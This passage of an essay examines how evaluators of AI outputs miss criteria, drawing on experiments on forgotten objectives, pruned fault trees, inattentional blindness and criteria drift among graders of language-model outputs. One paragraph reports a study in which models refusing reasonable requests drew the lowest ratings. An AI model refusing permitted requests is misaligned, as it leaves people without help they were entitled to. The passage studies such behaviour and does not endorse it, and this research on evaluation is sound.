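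Suppose the rater is working out why a patient complained about a reply. She assigns a probability of 0.6 to a factual error and 0.4 to a rude tone. A colleague then suggests that the reply revealed something private, and she assigns this 0.2. She divides the remaining 0.8 in the same proportions as before, so the factual error gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and the rude tone gets 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The error is still one and a half times as likely as the rude tone. The rule does not determine the 0.2, which she has to estimate in some other way.

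In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule may be defensible in the limited cases its advocates consider, but argue that it is not a general requirement of rationality. In one of their examples, you see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You become convinced that she and your friend are having an affair. Then another friend suggests they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which you had not considered. It is now reasonable to think an affair less likely, relative to the two simply being good friends, than you did before, so the ratio between the probabilities of those two explanations has changed.

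The same could happen with the complaint. If the rater suspected rudeness mainly because the patient was furious, a betrayed secret would explain the fury just as well. The rater should then take more probability from the rude tone than from the factual error, leaving perhaps 0.55 for the error and 0.25 for the tone.

The surprise party adds a new possibility, whereas a missed dimension usually divides the old ones. A rater sorting replies into accurate and inaccurate may realise that replies of either kind may or may not leak information. Steele and Stefánsson argue that the ratio can rightly change here too. In their example, someone wonders whether the local cinema will show a thriller or a comedy, in French or German, and then realises that the difficulty of the language also matters. She thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would pick a film in easy language, which she associates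 with thrillers, so she becomes more confident that the film is a thriller.

When an evaluator thinks of a new consideration, adding a line to the rubric may not be enough. Suppose a rater has been rewarding specific replies because she takes specificity as a sign of medical competence. Once she thinks of privacy leaks, she notices that the most specific replies contain details copied from other patients' records. She should mark those replies down for privacy and also reconsider how strongly their specificity indicates competence.

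One defense of reverse Bayesianism splits the change into two steps. The person first adds the new possibility and keeps the old ratios, and then learns something from it that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as artificial, because nothing happens between the two steps that would prompt the second. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) instead has the person first revise the set of possibilities she has in mind and then extend her beliefs to cover it. He argues that philosophers need a theory of the first stage before they can state a rule such as reverse Bayesianism for the second.

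Schipper (2025) shows that a person with even slight doubts about her original probabilities can appear to break the rule of reverse Bayesianism. In his model, she has several candidate sets of probabilities and uses the one she trusts most. When she becomes aware of an event, she updates every set by reverse Bayesianism, but she may then trust a different set most. He suggests that the model may suit experiences and ideas that transform a person. The father who changed his mind about posting pictures of his daughter might be an example.

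*Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on what people actually do. In it, 344 students watched 20 draws from an urn containing 36 balls worth 190 tokens each and 24 worth 80, though the students did not know these numbers. After they had estimated the chance of each prize, the experimenters revealed a hidden urn of 15 balls with a different value and emptied it into the first. The correct probabilities for the original prizes fell from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.48 and 0.32, as in the example of the complaint.

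In three of the four versions of the experiment, the ratio between the students' two estimates did not shift systematically. In the fourth, it moved one way for 61 of 100 students and the other way for 29. Across all four versions, only about a fifth of the students kept exactly the same ratio. The errors of the rest largely cancelled out, so the rule describes the average student better than it describes most individuals.

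The rule should hold for the urn, because adding new balls does not change the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson's objection concerns discoveries that do change how the old possibilities look. *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the research, includes a situation closer to this. When the whole regime might have changed, participants eventually abandoned their model of the old world for a completely different one.

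### Expecting to have missed something

The rater cannot know that she is unaware of leaks in particular, but she can know that she is unaware of something, as Dekel and colleagues explicitly allow. Logicians distinguish the two with a quantifier. "I know that there is some p of which I am unaware" is consistent, but "I know that I am unaware of leaks" is not.

Karni and Vierø (2014) extend their theory to people who expect to discover things they cannot yet imagine. Such a person has a belief about how likely she is to discover an unknown consequence and a utility for that consequence, even though she cannot describe it and it may not exist. Philosophers have proposed a similar idea called a catch-all, a proposition that means "none of the above" and has its own probability.

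A catch-all is enough to justify several precautions. If the clinic thinks there is a 5% chance of a serious flaw that nobody has thought of, it can release the chatbot to 100 patients before releasing it to 100,000, keep the old telephone line open, set money aside for claims, and put a blank box on the complaint form. Nobody has to name the flaw to do any of this. Freezing every attribute left out of a machine's goal, a remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed, is the same sort of precaution.

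A catch-all gives the rater nothing specific to look for, however. She cannot check a reply for a flaw she cannot describe, or ask a colleague to do so. A general suspicion also does not help her choose between two drafts, because it applies equally to the one that contains somebody's medical history and the one that does not. She will still pick whichever seems more accurate. At most, she can be warier of drafts unlike any she has seen before.

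Even judging which choices are reversible depends on what the rater has in mind. A rater who is thinking only about accuracy may consider it safe to send a doubtful reply, because the clinic can send a correction the next day. She may not notice that the reply also tells the patient about a neighbour's diagnosis, which a correction cannot undo.

People do not always leave some probability for unknown outcomes. In the urn experiment, the students' estimates for the two known prizes did not have to add up to 100%, so any remainder can be read as the probability they gave to a prize they had not seen. Before the surprise, 327 of the 344 students left no remainder, including 182 of the 193 whom the experimenters had warned that new kinds of ball might be added to the urn. This may have been reasonable, since they had just watched 20 draws in which only two prizes appeared.

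In a second experiment, Becker and colleagues asked about the unknown directly. The 174 students drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns, without knowing which colours were possible, and after each draw they estimated the chance of any colour they had not yet seen. Their estimates fell as they drew more marbles, but *Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2022), an earlier draft of the paper, reports that about a third of the students still expected an unseen colour after the last draw. That is not unreasonable, because 30 draws would miss a colour that makes up one marble in 100 about 74% of the time. The experiments differ in several ways, so they do not prove that the direct question made the difference, but adding such a question to an evaluation form takes little effort.

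Expecting the unknown does not necessarily make people cautious. In the first experiment, students who had been warned about new prizes asked for 135 to 138 tokens on average to sell their chance of a prize from the urn, while students who had not been warned asked for about 110. Becker and colleagues read this as hope outweighing fear, though they note that people tend to give higher valuations to more uncertain prospects when asked for a selling price.

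### Estimating how much is unseen

How much caution is appropriate depends on how much the evaluators are likely to have missed. Statistical methods can estimate this, but they cannot identify what was missed.

In 1953, I. J. Good published a method for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a type not yet seen, and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose a team has logged 200 failures of a chatbot and sorted them into types, and 12 of the failures are the only one of their type. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new type is 12/200, or 6%. If someone removed a random entry from the log, the chance that its type appeared nowhere else in the log would be 12 in 200. The next failure should relate to the log in almost the same way as the removed entry relates to the other 199, as long as the chatbot and its users stay the same.

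The 6% is a share of failures, so it cannot be used to work out how many types are missing. There could be 60 unseen types that each account for one failure in 1,000, or 600 that each account for one in 10,000. The estimate also does not measure how serious the unseen types are.

A second method, capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. Biologists catch, mark and release some fish, then later check how many fish in a second catch have marks. Evaluators can similarly use the overlap between two sets of findings to estimate the total number of problems. Suppose one evaluator finds 20 problems and another finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The first evaluator found 10 of the second's 15, or two thirds. If she also found two thirds of all problems, the total is 30. Together they found 25, so about five remain unseen.

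The answer depends heavily on the overlap, which is the number of problems both evaluators found. In the table, the evaluators' totals stay at 20 and 15 and only the overlap changes. Agreement is the overlap as a percentage of the problems that at least one evaluator found.

| Problems both found | Problems at least one found | Agreement | Estimated total | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
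| 13 | 22 | 59% | 23 | 1 |
| 10 | 25 | 40% | 30 | 5 |
| 5 | 30 | 17% | 60 | 30 |
| 2 | 33 | 6% | 150 | 117 |

In *The Evaluator Effect* (2001), Morten Hertzum and Niels Ebbe Jacobsen reviewed 11 studies of people looking for usability problems in software. The average agreement between two evaluators who used the same method on the same system ranged from 5% to 65%. Both novices and experienced evaluators disagreed among themselves, over severe problems as well as cosmetic ones. In an earlier experiment by Jacobsen, Hertzum and Bonnie John, four evaluators analysed the same recordings of usability tests and found a total of 93 problems. Only 20% of these were found by all four evaluators, and 46% were found by just one.

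Results like these are a good reason to use more than one evaluator, but they do not directly show how many problems remain unseen. An estimate based on the overlap between evaluators' reports will be too high if evaluators report things that are not really problems, because few others will report the same ones. It will also be too high if the evaluators divide the work. For example, a lawyer and a designer could together find nearly every problem but have few findings in common.

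The more worrying error is to underestimate the total, which happens when some problems are much easier to find than others. Suppose there are 100 problems, and two evaluators each have a 90% chance of finding each of 20 obvious ones and a 10% chance of finding each of 80 obscure ones. On average, each evaluator finds 26 problems and the two share 17, almost all of them obvious. The estimated total is 26 × 26 / 17, or about 40. Together the evaluators have found 35, so they would conclude that they had missed about five problems when they had missed 65.

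Shared blind spots are the extreme case, because no evaluator has any chance of finding the problem. Suppose the two evaluators who found 20 and 15 problems were looking at a system with 30 problems they could recognise and another 50 that violated somebody's privacy, a value neither had in mind. They would still find 20 and 15, with 10 in common, and the estimate would still be 30.

Good-Turing fails for the same reason. Suppose that 50 privacy violations occurred while the team was recording its 200 failures, and that nobody recognised them. The estimate would still be 6%, but privacy violations alone would make up 20% of the 250 failures. Adding 6% of the other failures brings the share of types missing from the log to about a quarter of all failures. The 6% may still accurately forecast how often the next failure the team records will be of a new type, because the same people are keeping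 the log.

A shared rubric can make the estimated number of unseen problems too low. If the rubric narrows what raters notice, their lists of problems will overlap more and the estimate will fall, even though nobody has found anything new. The estimate will rise in response to a blind spot only if at least one rater records a violation that the others miss. Methods that search for missing dimensions aim to encourage this.

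Both estimates therefore cover only what someone would recognise on meeting it, which includes much that nobody has thought of in advance. A student who has never considered green marbles will notice the first one, and Wittgenstein's man objected to the dice as soon as he learned about them. If people remember a forgotten value when they see it violated, they log the violation and the estimates work. But the father would not have logged the photographs. He would have recorded no failures for years, and he could not have estimated from an empty log how many he was missing.

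## Experiments on what people fail to list and fail to see

Researchers can study forgotten values fairly directly, because people accept them as soon as someone points them out. A researcher can ask people to write down everything that matters to them in a decision, then show them a longer list and count what they add.

In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) tested how well people can list their own objectives, using business students as participants. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had tested this before. They defined an objective as anything a person wants to achieve by making a decision. Someone planning a summer holiday, for example, might want to see a new part of the country, spend time outdoors and keep costs down.

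### How many of their own objectives people can name

In the first study, 84 MBA students from eight universities imagined that they were planning to take an MBA and had not yet chosen a school. They had all made this choice in real life, so they should have found it fairly easy to say what mattered. Each student completed four steps:

1. They wrote down every objective they thought relevant to the choice, on a page with 19 blank lines.
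2. They read a master list of 28 possible objectives, such as geographic location and the availability of electives, and ticked all those that were relevant to them.
3. They matched the objectives they had written down to the ones they had ticked. A broad objective could match several items on the master list.
4. They ranked their ten most important objectives.

If a student ticked an objective but could not match it to anything they had written, it counted as missed. The 62 students who correctly filled in the forms ticked an average of 13.6 objectives, of which they had listed 6.0 themselves and missed 7.6. Of these students, 71% had missed at least one of their own top five objectives, and 10% had missed the one they ranked first.

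Students were better at remembering the important objectives. They missed 56% of all the objectives they ticked, so they would have missed about 2.8 of their top five if importance had made no difference, but they missed only 1.4.

These students ranked their objectives right after finding out which ones they had missed. Some may therefore have favoured their own objectives to look competent, and others may have overrated the missed ones after seeing how many there were. In the second study, executive MBA students circled their ten most important objectives and ranked them by email about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. This time 35% had missed their top objective and 79% had missed at least one of their top five. Within the top ten, the missed objectives had an average rank of 5.8 and the listed ones 5.1, where 1 is the most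 important.

In the third study, Bond and colleagues gave students a week to list their objectives for a decision they were making at the time, the choice of a summer internship. Returning to the question over several days might help if, as Benjamin Franklin wrote in 1772, difficult choices are difficult chiefly because the reasons for and against do not all come to mind at once. The researchers told the students to think about the question several times, reminded them halfway through and encouraged them to consult other people. The students still missed more than half of the objectives they later ticked. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the missed objectives 6.8 for importance on average, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had listed.

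| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | MBA programme | MBA programme | Summer internship |
| Students | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Items on the master list | 28 | 31 | 29 |
| Objectives ticked | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Ticked and already listed | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Ticked but missed | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

The third study shows that a week was not enough for people to list all their internship objectives. It does not show whether the week helped, because no comparison group had to list its objectives in one sitting. In a 2010 follow-up, the researchers tested prompts for listing more objectives.

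Laziness could explain all these results. Bond and colleagues reply that if the students were lazy, those who listed the fewest objectives in the first study should have missed the most, but they found no such pattern (the correlation was slightly positive, at 0.18, and not significant). This is weak evidence, because students who tick more items will tend to have both more matches and more misses, which could hide the effect of laziness. A better argument is that almost every student listed some objectives that did not make their top ten, so they had not stopped after writing down the most important ones.

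Bond and colleagues also describe a case in which the participants had strong reasons to try. In 1995 Ralph Keeney, one of the three researchers, began helping Seagate Software work out its objectives. The disk-drive maker Seagate Technology had created this new company by buying about a dozen firms. Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each. He first asked what they wanted the company to achieve, then asked about areas they had barely covered, and later sent each a written list to correct and extend.

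The combined list contained 39 specific objectives. The executives had each named an average of 14 of them, or 36%, and only one had named more than half. All 12 had named an objective about building a good software organisation, but only one had named any about contributing to society, even though society was one of the topics Keeney had prepared.

The executives agreed as a group that the combined list represented what the company wanted. Their agreement is weaker evidence than the students' ticks, because people in a meeting may accept a colleague's objective without sharing it. The only executive to mention society may have reminded the other 11 of something they cared about, or the others may have seen no reason to object.

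### Whether the master list suggested the answers

The same doubt applies to the students, though less strongly. A master list may make an objective seem relevant to someone who had never cared about it. In all three studies, students ticked about half of the items on the list, so a longer list might well have produced more "missed" objectives.

Bond and colleagues think it unlikely that students ticked extra items to appear thorough, because the students were anonymous and would have had little reason to then rate those items as important. However, a student could sincerely find an objective important after reading it, even if they had not held it before.

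The third study partly checked whether students would call any objective important. When students rated their objectives, the researchers added "allows me to mentor other employees", which was not on the master list and which no student had mentioned. It sounds respectable, but its average rating was only 2.9 out of 9, so the students were not calling everything important. Still, this was only one item, few summer interns are in a position to mentor anyone, and the researchers had chosen it because they expected a low rating.

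They also had every student rate an objective that only five had ticked, improving their communication skills, and its average rating was 4.7. Either the students cared somewhat about things they had not ticked, or being asked to rate something made it seem more important. The objectives they had missed still averaged 6.8, and suggestion alone can't easily explain that difference of about two points.

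Researchers could learn more by looking at what people did before they saw the list. For example, if a student who ticks "geographic location" had asked the schools about housing or looked up train times, they probably already cared about location and forgot to write it down.

The number of objectives students miss also depends on how finely the master list divides them. The internship list has separate items for improving one's attractiveness to employers, enhancing one's résumé and working for a well-respected company. A student who wrote "good for my career" may have had all of these in mind but matched only one. But many students matched generously. One matched "provides an enjoyable environment" to making good networking contacts. Bond and colleagues conclude that students missed more than the figures show. I would not put much weight on the exact proportion, but I doubt that changing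 the matching would eliminate the gap.

Forgetting to list something is also different from failing to notice it. A student who did not write down location may still object to a school when they learn it is three hours from the nearest city. Bond and colleagues acknowledge having no direct evidence that the omissions lead to worse decisions. Their results apply most directly to people who write rubrics, since that task also starts with a blank page. Someone who writes a rubric alone and from memory could easily leave out half the criteria they would accept if they saw them.

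### Noticing gaps in somebody else's list

Raters often work from a rubric that someone else wrote, so it matters whether they notice what it leaves out. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied a similar problem. Engineers assess the safety of complex systems with fault trees, which are diagrams that break a failure down into its possible causes. The experiment used a fault tree showing why a car might fail to start.

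*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which one group of students saw a full tree with six branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. Two other groups saw pruned trees with only three of these branches. The first left out the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, and the second left out the other three. Every tree also had a category called "all other problems", and the instructions warned that the named categories probably did not cover everything.

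The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each category caused. Anyone who noticed that the ignition system was missing should have counted its failures under "all other problems". Students who saw the full tree attributed 39 failures in 100 to the three branches missing from the first pruned tree, and 7.8 to "all other problems". Students who saw that pruned tree should have put about 46.8 under "all other problems", but they put only 14.0.

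| Group | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the pruned tree | What it should have been | Share of missing failures moved to "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first pruned tree | 7.8 | 14.0 | 46.8 | 16% |
| Students, second pruned tree | 7.8 | 22.7 | 61.1 | 28% |
| Mechanics, first pruned tree | 6.0 | 21.5 | 44.1 | 41% |

People attributed most of the failures from the missing branches to the branches that remained. Students who saw the first pruned tree blamed the battery for 43 failures in 100, compared with 26 for those who saw the full tree.

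The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students were. The last column of the table suggests a larger difference, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing failures to "other" and the students who saw the same tree moved 16%. The comparison is rough because there were only 29 mechanics in total, but a later paper, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also reports a benefit from knowledge. People who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, though they still failed to adjust fully for missing branches.

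Some students may have thought of the missing causes but counted them under the categories they were shown. Someone who thought of a faulty ignition, for example, might have counted it as a battery problem because both are electrical. The number of categories may also have affected the students' answers. People who are unsure how to divide 100 points may start from an even split, which gives each category about 14 points on the full tree and 25 on a pruned one.

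A second study makes the first of these explanations less convincing. People who saw a pruned tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. If they had merely counted ignition failures under the battery, that overall estimate should not have changed.

The experiment suggests that adding a catch-all such as "all other problems" to a rubric will not make raters think of what the rubric omits. Giving raters a partial list may even be worse than giving them none, though the experiment did not test this, because every group received a tree.

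### Overlooking something in plain view

Neither the students listing objectives nor the people studying fault trees had a violation in front of them. Experiments on perception come closer, because people look directly at what they miss. But they miss an unexpected object, not a violation of a value, so these experiments support the claim only by analogy.

In *The invisible gorilla strikes again*, Drew, Vo and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search for lung nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. According to Radiology Today, the radiologists examined five chest scans with an average of ten nodules each, and the researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last one. The gorilla was 48 times the size of a typical nodule, or about as big as a matchbox according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The (Really Scary) Invisible Gorilla*, and it faded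 in and out over five successive images.

The radiologists could scroll freely through the scans, and they passed the gorilla more than four times on average. Afterwards the researchers asked them whether the last scan had seemed different, then whether they had noticed anything unusual, and finally whether they had seen a gorilla. Twenty of the 24 had not seen it. All 20 saw it when they looked at the image again, so it was not hard to see. Eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked straight at it.

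Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. People who are busy with one task often fail to see something obvious but unrelated to it. The radiologists resemble the man who watched the children throw dice for pennies and checked only that they understood the rules and were not bored.

Naming the gorilla in the last question did not help the radiologists, because they needed to look at the scan again and no longer had it in front of them. If values work the same way, asking raters at the end of the day whether any reply revealed something private may not be enough. They may have to reread the replies with privacy in mind.

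Nobody expects to see a gorilla in a lung, and it has no medical significance, so Trafton Drew led a follow-up study using abnormalities that radiologists should report. He told the University of Utah that many radiology errors are visible in retrospect, meaning that the signs were on the original scan. In the follow-up, 50 radiologists searched for lung nodules in a series of scans, the last of which also showed a large breast tumour and enlarged lymph nodes. Of these radiologists, 66% missed the tumour and 30% missed the lymph nodes. When another 30 radiologists searched for a wider range of abnormalities, only 3% missed the tumour and 10% missed the lymph nodes.

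This is close to the test of naming a dimension without pointing to the violation, because the wider instructions did not mention a breast tumour or tell the radiologists where to look. Both groups had the training to recognise a tumour and presumably cared about finding one, but they differed in what they were looking for.

### Sensing that something is wrong before seeing what

The gorilla experiment measured whether people noticed the gorilla, but not whether it affected them in some other way. An older experiment recorded what people said while they did not yet recognise what they were seeing.

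In *On the Perception of Incongruity*, Bruner and Postman (1949) showed playing cards to 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe. Each student saw five cards, one to four of which had the wrong colour for their suit, such as a black three of hearts or a red six of spades. A device called a tachistoscope showed each card three times for 10 milliseconds, then for longer, up to a full second, until the student had identified it correctly twice in a row. After each exposure, the students reported everything they saw or thought they saw.

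Participants needed an average of 28 milliseconds to identify a normal card and 114 to identify a trick card. They identified every normal card within 350 milliseconds, but failed to identify about a tenth of the trick cards even at a full second.

At least once, 27 of the 28 students confidently reported a trick card as a normal one. They reported a red six of spades, for example, as an ordinary six of spades or six of hearts. One student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row.

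Half of the students also reported in-between colours for red spades and clubs, such as brown, purple or black in red light. Only 15% reported such colours for the normal red cards, even though the researchers had painted both with the same red, which did not exactly match that of a real playing card.

Other students sensed that something was wrong before they could say what. Six of them complained about the position of the symbols. Looking at a black four of hearts, one said, "The spades are turned the wrong way, I think." The symbols were indeed the wrong way up for spades, but the student had not realised that they were hearts. Four of the six eventually identified their cards.

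The students' different reactions correspond to the strong and weak forms of the claim about values. A student who confidently reports an ordinary six of spades shows no sign of having registered the wrong colour, which fits the strong form. A student who reports a purple six has registered some of the red without recognising it, which is closer to the weak form. The same person could do both at different exposures. Bruner and Postman learned of the purple sixes only because students could describe whatever they saw instead of ticking one of the four suits on a form.

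People who sense a problem may also blame the wrong feature. Two students became unsure how many symbols were on the card after counting them correctly. In a further exploratory experiment, Bruner and Postman used stranger cards, such as one with 11 diamonds labelled as a "fifteen of diamonds". People doubted the number, then the suit, then the colour, and occasionally even the size of the card. Likewise, the reason a rater gives for a low score may not be what caused it.

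Experience with trick cards seemed to help students identify others. They needed 360 milliseconds to identify a trick card if it was the first card they saw, and 420 if they had already seen only normal ones. After one trick card, they needed 230 milliseconds for the next, and after two or three, only 84. Some of this improvement could come from practice with the device, which Bruner and Postman admit their design cannot fully separate from experience with trick cards. However, practice with normal cards did not help students identify trick ones. By analogy, raters who have seen a few violations may notice others more easily, at least if they are of the same kind.

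At least some of the reported figures are probably not ordinary averages. The times for the first to fourth trick cards are 360, 230, 84 and 84 milliseconds. Every student saw a first trick card and nobody saw more than four, so the overall average could not be below about 190 milliseconds, but it is reported as 114.

Bruner and Postman concluded that people resist seeing what they do not expect. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn made their experiment famous by using it to illustrate how scientists overlook anomalies. *Playing Cards with Thomas Kuhn* (Horner and Tung, 2011) re-examined it. FORRT's replication database entry, *On the Perception of Incongruity*, classes the outcome of that re-examination as mixed and quotes its conclusion that the findings are "inconsistent with an interpretation of resistance to incongruities". People might be slow to recognise a red spade simply because they have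 rarely seen one. Examples should help evaluators who are unfamiliar with a kind of violation, but may do less for those who resist seeing it.

### What the experiments leave untested

The studies of objectives test forgotten values, and the fault-tree studies test forgotten causes. The playing-card experiment is an analogy for unnamed values, because some students felt that something was wrong but could not say what. None of these experiments tests unformed values, which people do not yet hold.

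Bond and colleagues' method could not detect a value that a student had not yet formed, because the researchers counted any objective the student left unticked as irrelevant to that student. If the father who posted pictures of his small daughter had received a master list of things to consider before sharing a photograph, he would have left "whether she might mind one day" unticked, and the results would have shown that he had missed nothing.

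To study unformed values, researchers would have to question the same people more than once. They could give students the internship list before and after the summer, and look for objectives that the students read and rejected the first time but ticked the second. A student who rejected "is with a company whose culture I identify with" might tick it after ten weeks in an office where nobody spoke at lunch. Researchers could also give the list twice to students who had not yet started their internships, to measure how many answers change without one.

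## Studies of evaluators whose criteria change as they grade

The students in Bond and colleagues' study listed their objectives with nothing to prompt them, but people who grade AI outputs may see something in an output that reminds them of a criterion they forgot to list. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people grade outputs and found that the graders' criteria changed as they graded. The researchers called this criteria drift.

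All nine had built products on language models. Their task was to check the work of another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had read 100 tweets, picked up to three well-known entities from each and described each entity in a sentence. Its instructions told it not to make up entities and not to extract hashtags. The participants had up to 40 minutes to put together a set of automatic checks for these outputs, thinking aloud as they did so. They used a tool called EvalGen, which works in four steps:

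1. A language model reads the prompt and suggests criteria, which the user can edit, delete or add to.
2. The model writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as computer code or as instructions to an AI judge.
3. While they wait, the user marks individual outputs as good or bad.
4. For each criterion, the tool keeps the check that best matches the user's marks.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across new kinds of bad output. The same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants had a criterion that entities should be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output with an entity that wasn't one. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns.

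The rule about hashtags was also unclear. Given a tweet containing "#Nike", the model sometimes dropped the hash sign and listed Nike as an entity. One participant did not want Nike listed at all, while another wanted it listed without the sign. EvalGen gave both of them the same check, which looked for a hash sign and so matched only the second person's grades. A third participant, unsure about hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

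### Which criteria needed the outputs

Shankar and colleagues describe a circular problem in which people need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading outputs and explaining what is wrong with the bad ones. People can still get started by marking an output as bad on a rough impression and then asking themselves why. Two participants chose to grade some outputs before picking any criteria, and one of them found rules that were not in the prompt. A participant who had not done so said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

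Each new criterion can make earlier marks out of date, which creates extra work. Several participants went back and changed their marks. One instead twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to determine criteria completely before people judge outputs. Their study of nine people can show only that those nine did not do so. Eight of them were pleased that the suggested criteria, which the model had based on the prompt, reflected what they wanted. The researchers also noted people's delight when the tool suggested a criterion they had struggled to put into words. So someone else could have written many of the criteria in advance, even if the participants could not.

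The question about Nike is harder to foresee, because someone would have to imagine a tweet like that one. The change from "all" to "most" proper nouns depended on the model's outputs, because neither participant would have had a reason to relax the rule if the model had extracted only proper nouns.

That change lowered the standard to fit what the model was doing, and a person who keeps seeing a certain kind of violation might likewise come to accept it. None of the changes that Shankar and colleagues describe concerns people whom an output might wrong. The changes show that grading brings new criteria to mind, but are weaker evidence that it brings neglected values to mind.

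### What experts, lay users and models each wrote down

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared the criteria people wrote before and after they saw AI answers. The participants were five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay users who had previously had help from a dietitian or a tutor. Each person worked on three prompts in their area, such as a request for weight-loss advice or for a hint with an algebra problem. They spent about ten minutes on each prompt writing criteria, then about 15 minutes reading three answers and adding to or revising their list. Five language models went through the same two stages.

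The table gives the average number of criteria per participant on some of the nutrition topics. The first number in each cell is for criteria based on the prompt alone, and the second is for criteria that participants added or revised after reading the answers.

| Topic | Dietitians | Lay users | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the diet | 1.2, then 2.0 | 0, then 0 | 1.2, then 0.2 |
| Asking the user follow-up questions | 2.6, then 0.6 | 0, then 0.4 | 0, then 0 |
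| Seeing a medical professional | 0.4, then 1.4 | 0.4, then 0.2 | 1.6, then 1.4 |
| Ease of understanding | 0, then 4.2 | 0.6, then 1.8 | 1.2, then 0.4 |
| Layout | 0, then 1.4 | 1.8, then 1.6 | 0.4, then 0.2 |

The dietitians' first criteria covered nutritional standards, such as limits on added sugar, and what they would need to know about the person. None mentioned layout or ease of understanding until they had read the answers, whereas lay users thought of both from the start. The models mostly restated the prompt, though they mentioned medical professionals more often than the dietitians did at first. These models date from 2024 and had minimal instructions, so newer ones may do better.

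After reading the answers, people added criteria about what was wrong or missing, but the models did not. One answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, which Szymanski and colleagues call potentially harmful. A dietitian added a criterion to exclude both.

The lay users read the same answers, but none of them wrote a criterion about a diet's safety at either stage. One asked for more explanation of which diets help people lose weight and which help them build muscle. It looks like one group routinely checks for something that another group does not think of. However, the lay users did write criteria about health more generally, so they may have had safety in mind but not known that a dietitian would object to the paleo diet. The researchers could have checked by asking them whether each diet was safe, without saying which one was not.

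Comparing the three groups' lists cannot reveal a criterion that all three missed, and privacy may be one. The dietitians wanted the system to ask about a person's dietary history and state of mind, but none of the 33 topics into which Szymanski and colleagues sorted the criteria covers what happens to that information. The participants may have considered privacy outside their task, since they were judging written answers and not a finished product.

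The groups' lists became more similar after they read the answers. Both people and models wrote criteria for things the answers already did well, such as giving clear steps, using headings and being encouraging. Szymanski and colleagues wonder whether this is real criteria drift or closer to overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely to work well on new ones. As with a shared rubric, this overlap could make the lists look more complete than they are.

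Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before they see any outputs, then return to review the outputs if resources allow. This seems sensible because the outputs can't influence the initial criteria, and the review lets experts add criteria they missed.

The study cannot show how much of the change came from reading the answers, because no comparison group spent another 15 minutes with the prompt alone. People may have thought of some of the later criteria simply because they had more time. The researchers also began by asking people questions such as what specific information an answer should include, which may have steered the dietitians towards content and away from layout.

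### What a single score contains

In both studies people could explain what they had noticed, but human feedback often consists of a single score or choice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) investigated what such a score reflects. One set of crowdworkers checked outputs for ten types of error, including harmful content, factual errors, repetition and refusals of reasonable requests. Another set rated the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they felt were important. The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall rating.

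Six of the ten types affected the ratings, and refusals lowered them most. Factual errors had a much smaller effect, as did inconsistency with the request, such as a summary that changes what the article said. The other four types had no measurable effect, but each occurred in less than 1% of outputs. Harmful content was one of these, so the study doesn't show whether raters would have marked it down if they had seen more of it.

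Factual errors may have had a small effect because raters didn't think about accuracy, thought about it but didn't spot the errors, or cared more about other things. A second experiment supports the idea that they failed to spot errors. Hosking and colleagues had models answer either authoritatively or cautiously, asked crowdworkers to check the answers for specific errors, and carefully checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers reported too few factual errors and missed more of them in the assertive answers. They missed these errors even though the form had asked about factual errors, so they had accuracy in mind.

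More assertive answers also got higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. This does not prove that an assertive tone raises ratings, because good answers may sound more assertive.

Raters also blamed the wrong feature. The researchers included some outputs that answered a different prompt from the one shown. Crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though the researchers had told them to judge facts regardless of the request. A developer reading those marks would try to correct the facts when the problem was relevance.

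Later work suggests that evaluators can think of a criterion and still apply it badly. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of chatbot answers paid more attention to references in the second round than in the first, but they tended to judge credibility by the number of references rather than by whether they were authentic or relevant. They also confused criteria with one another. Over the two rounds, they became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate.

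### Whether the criteria settle

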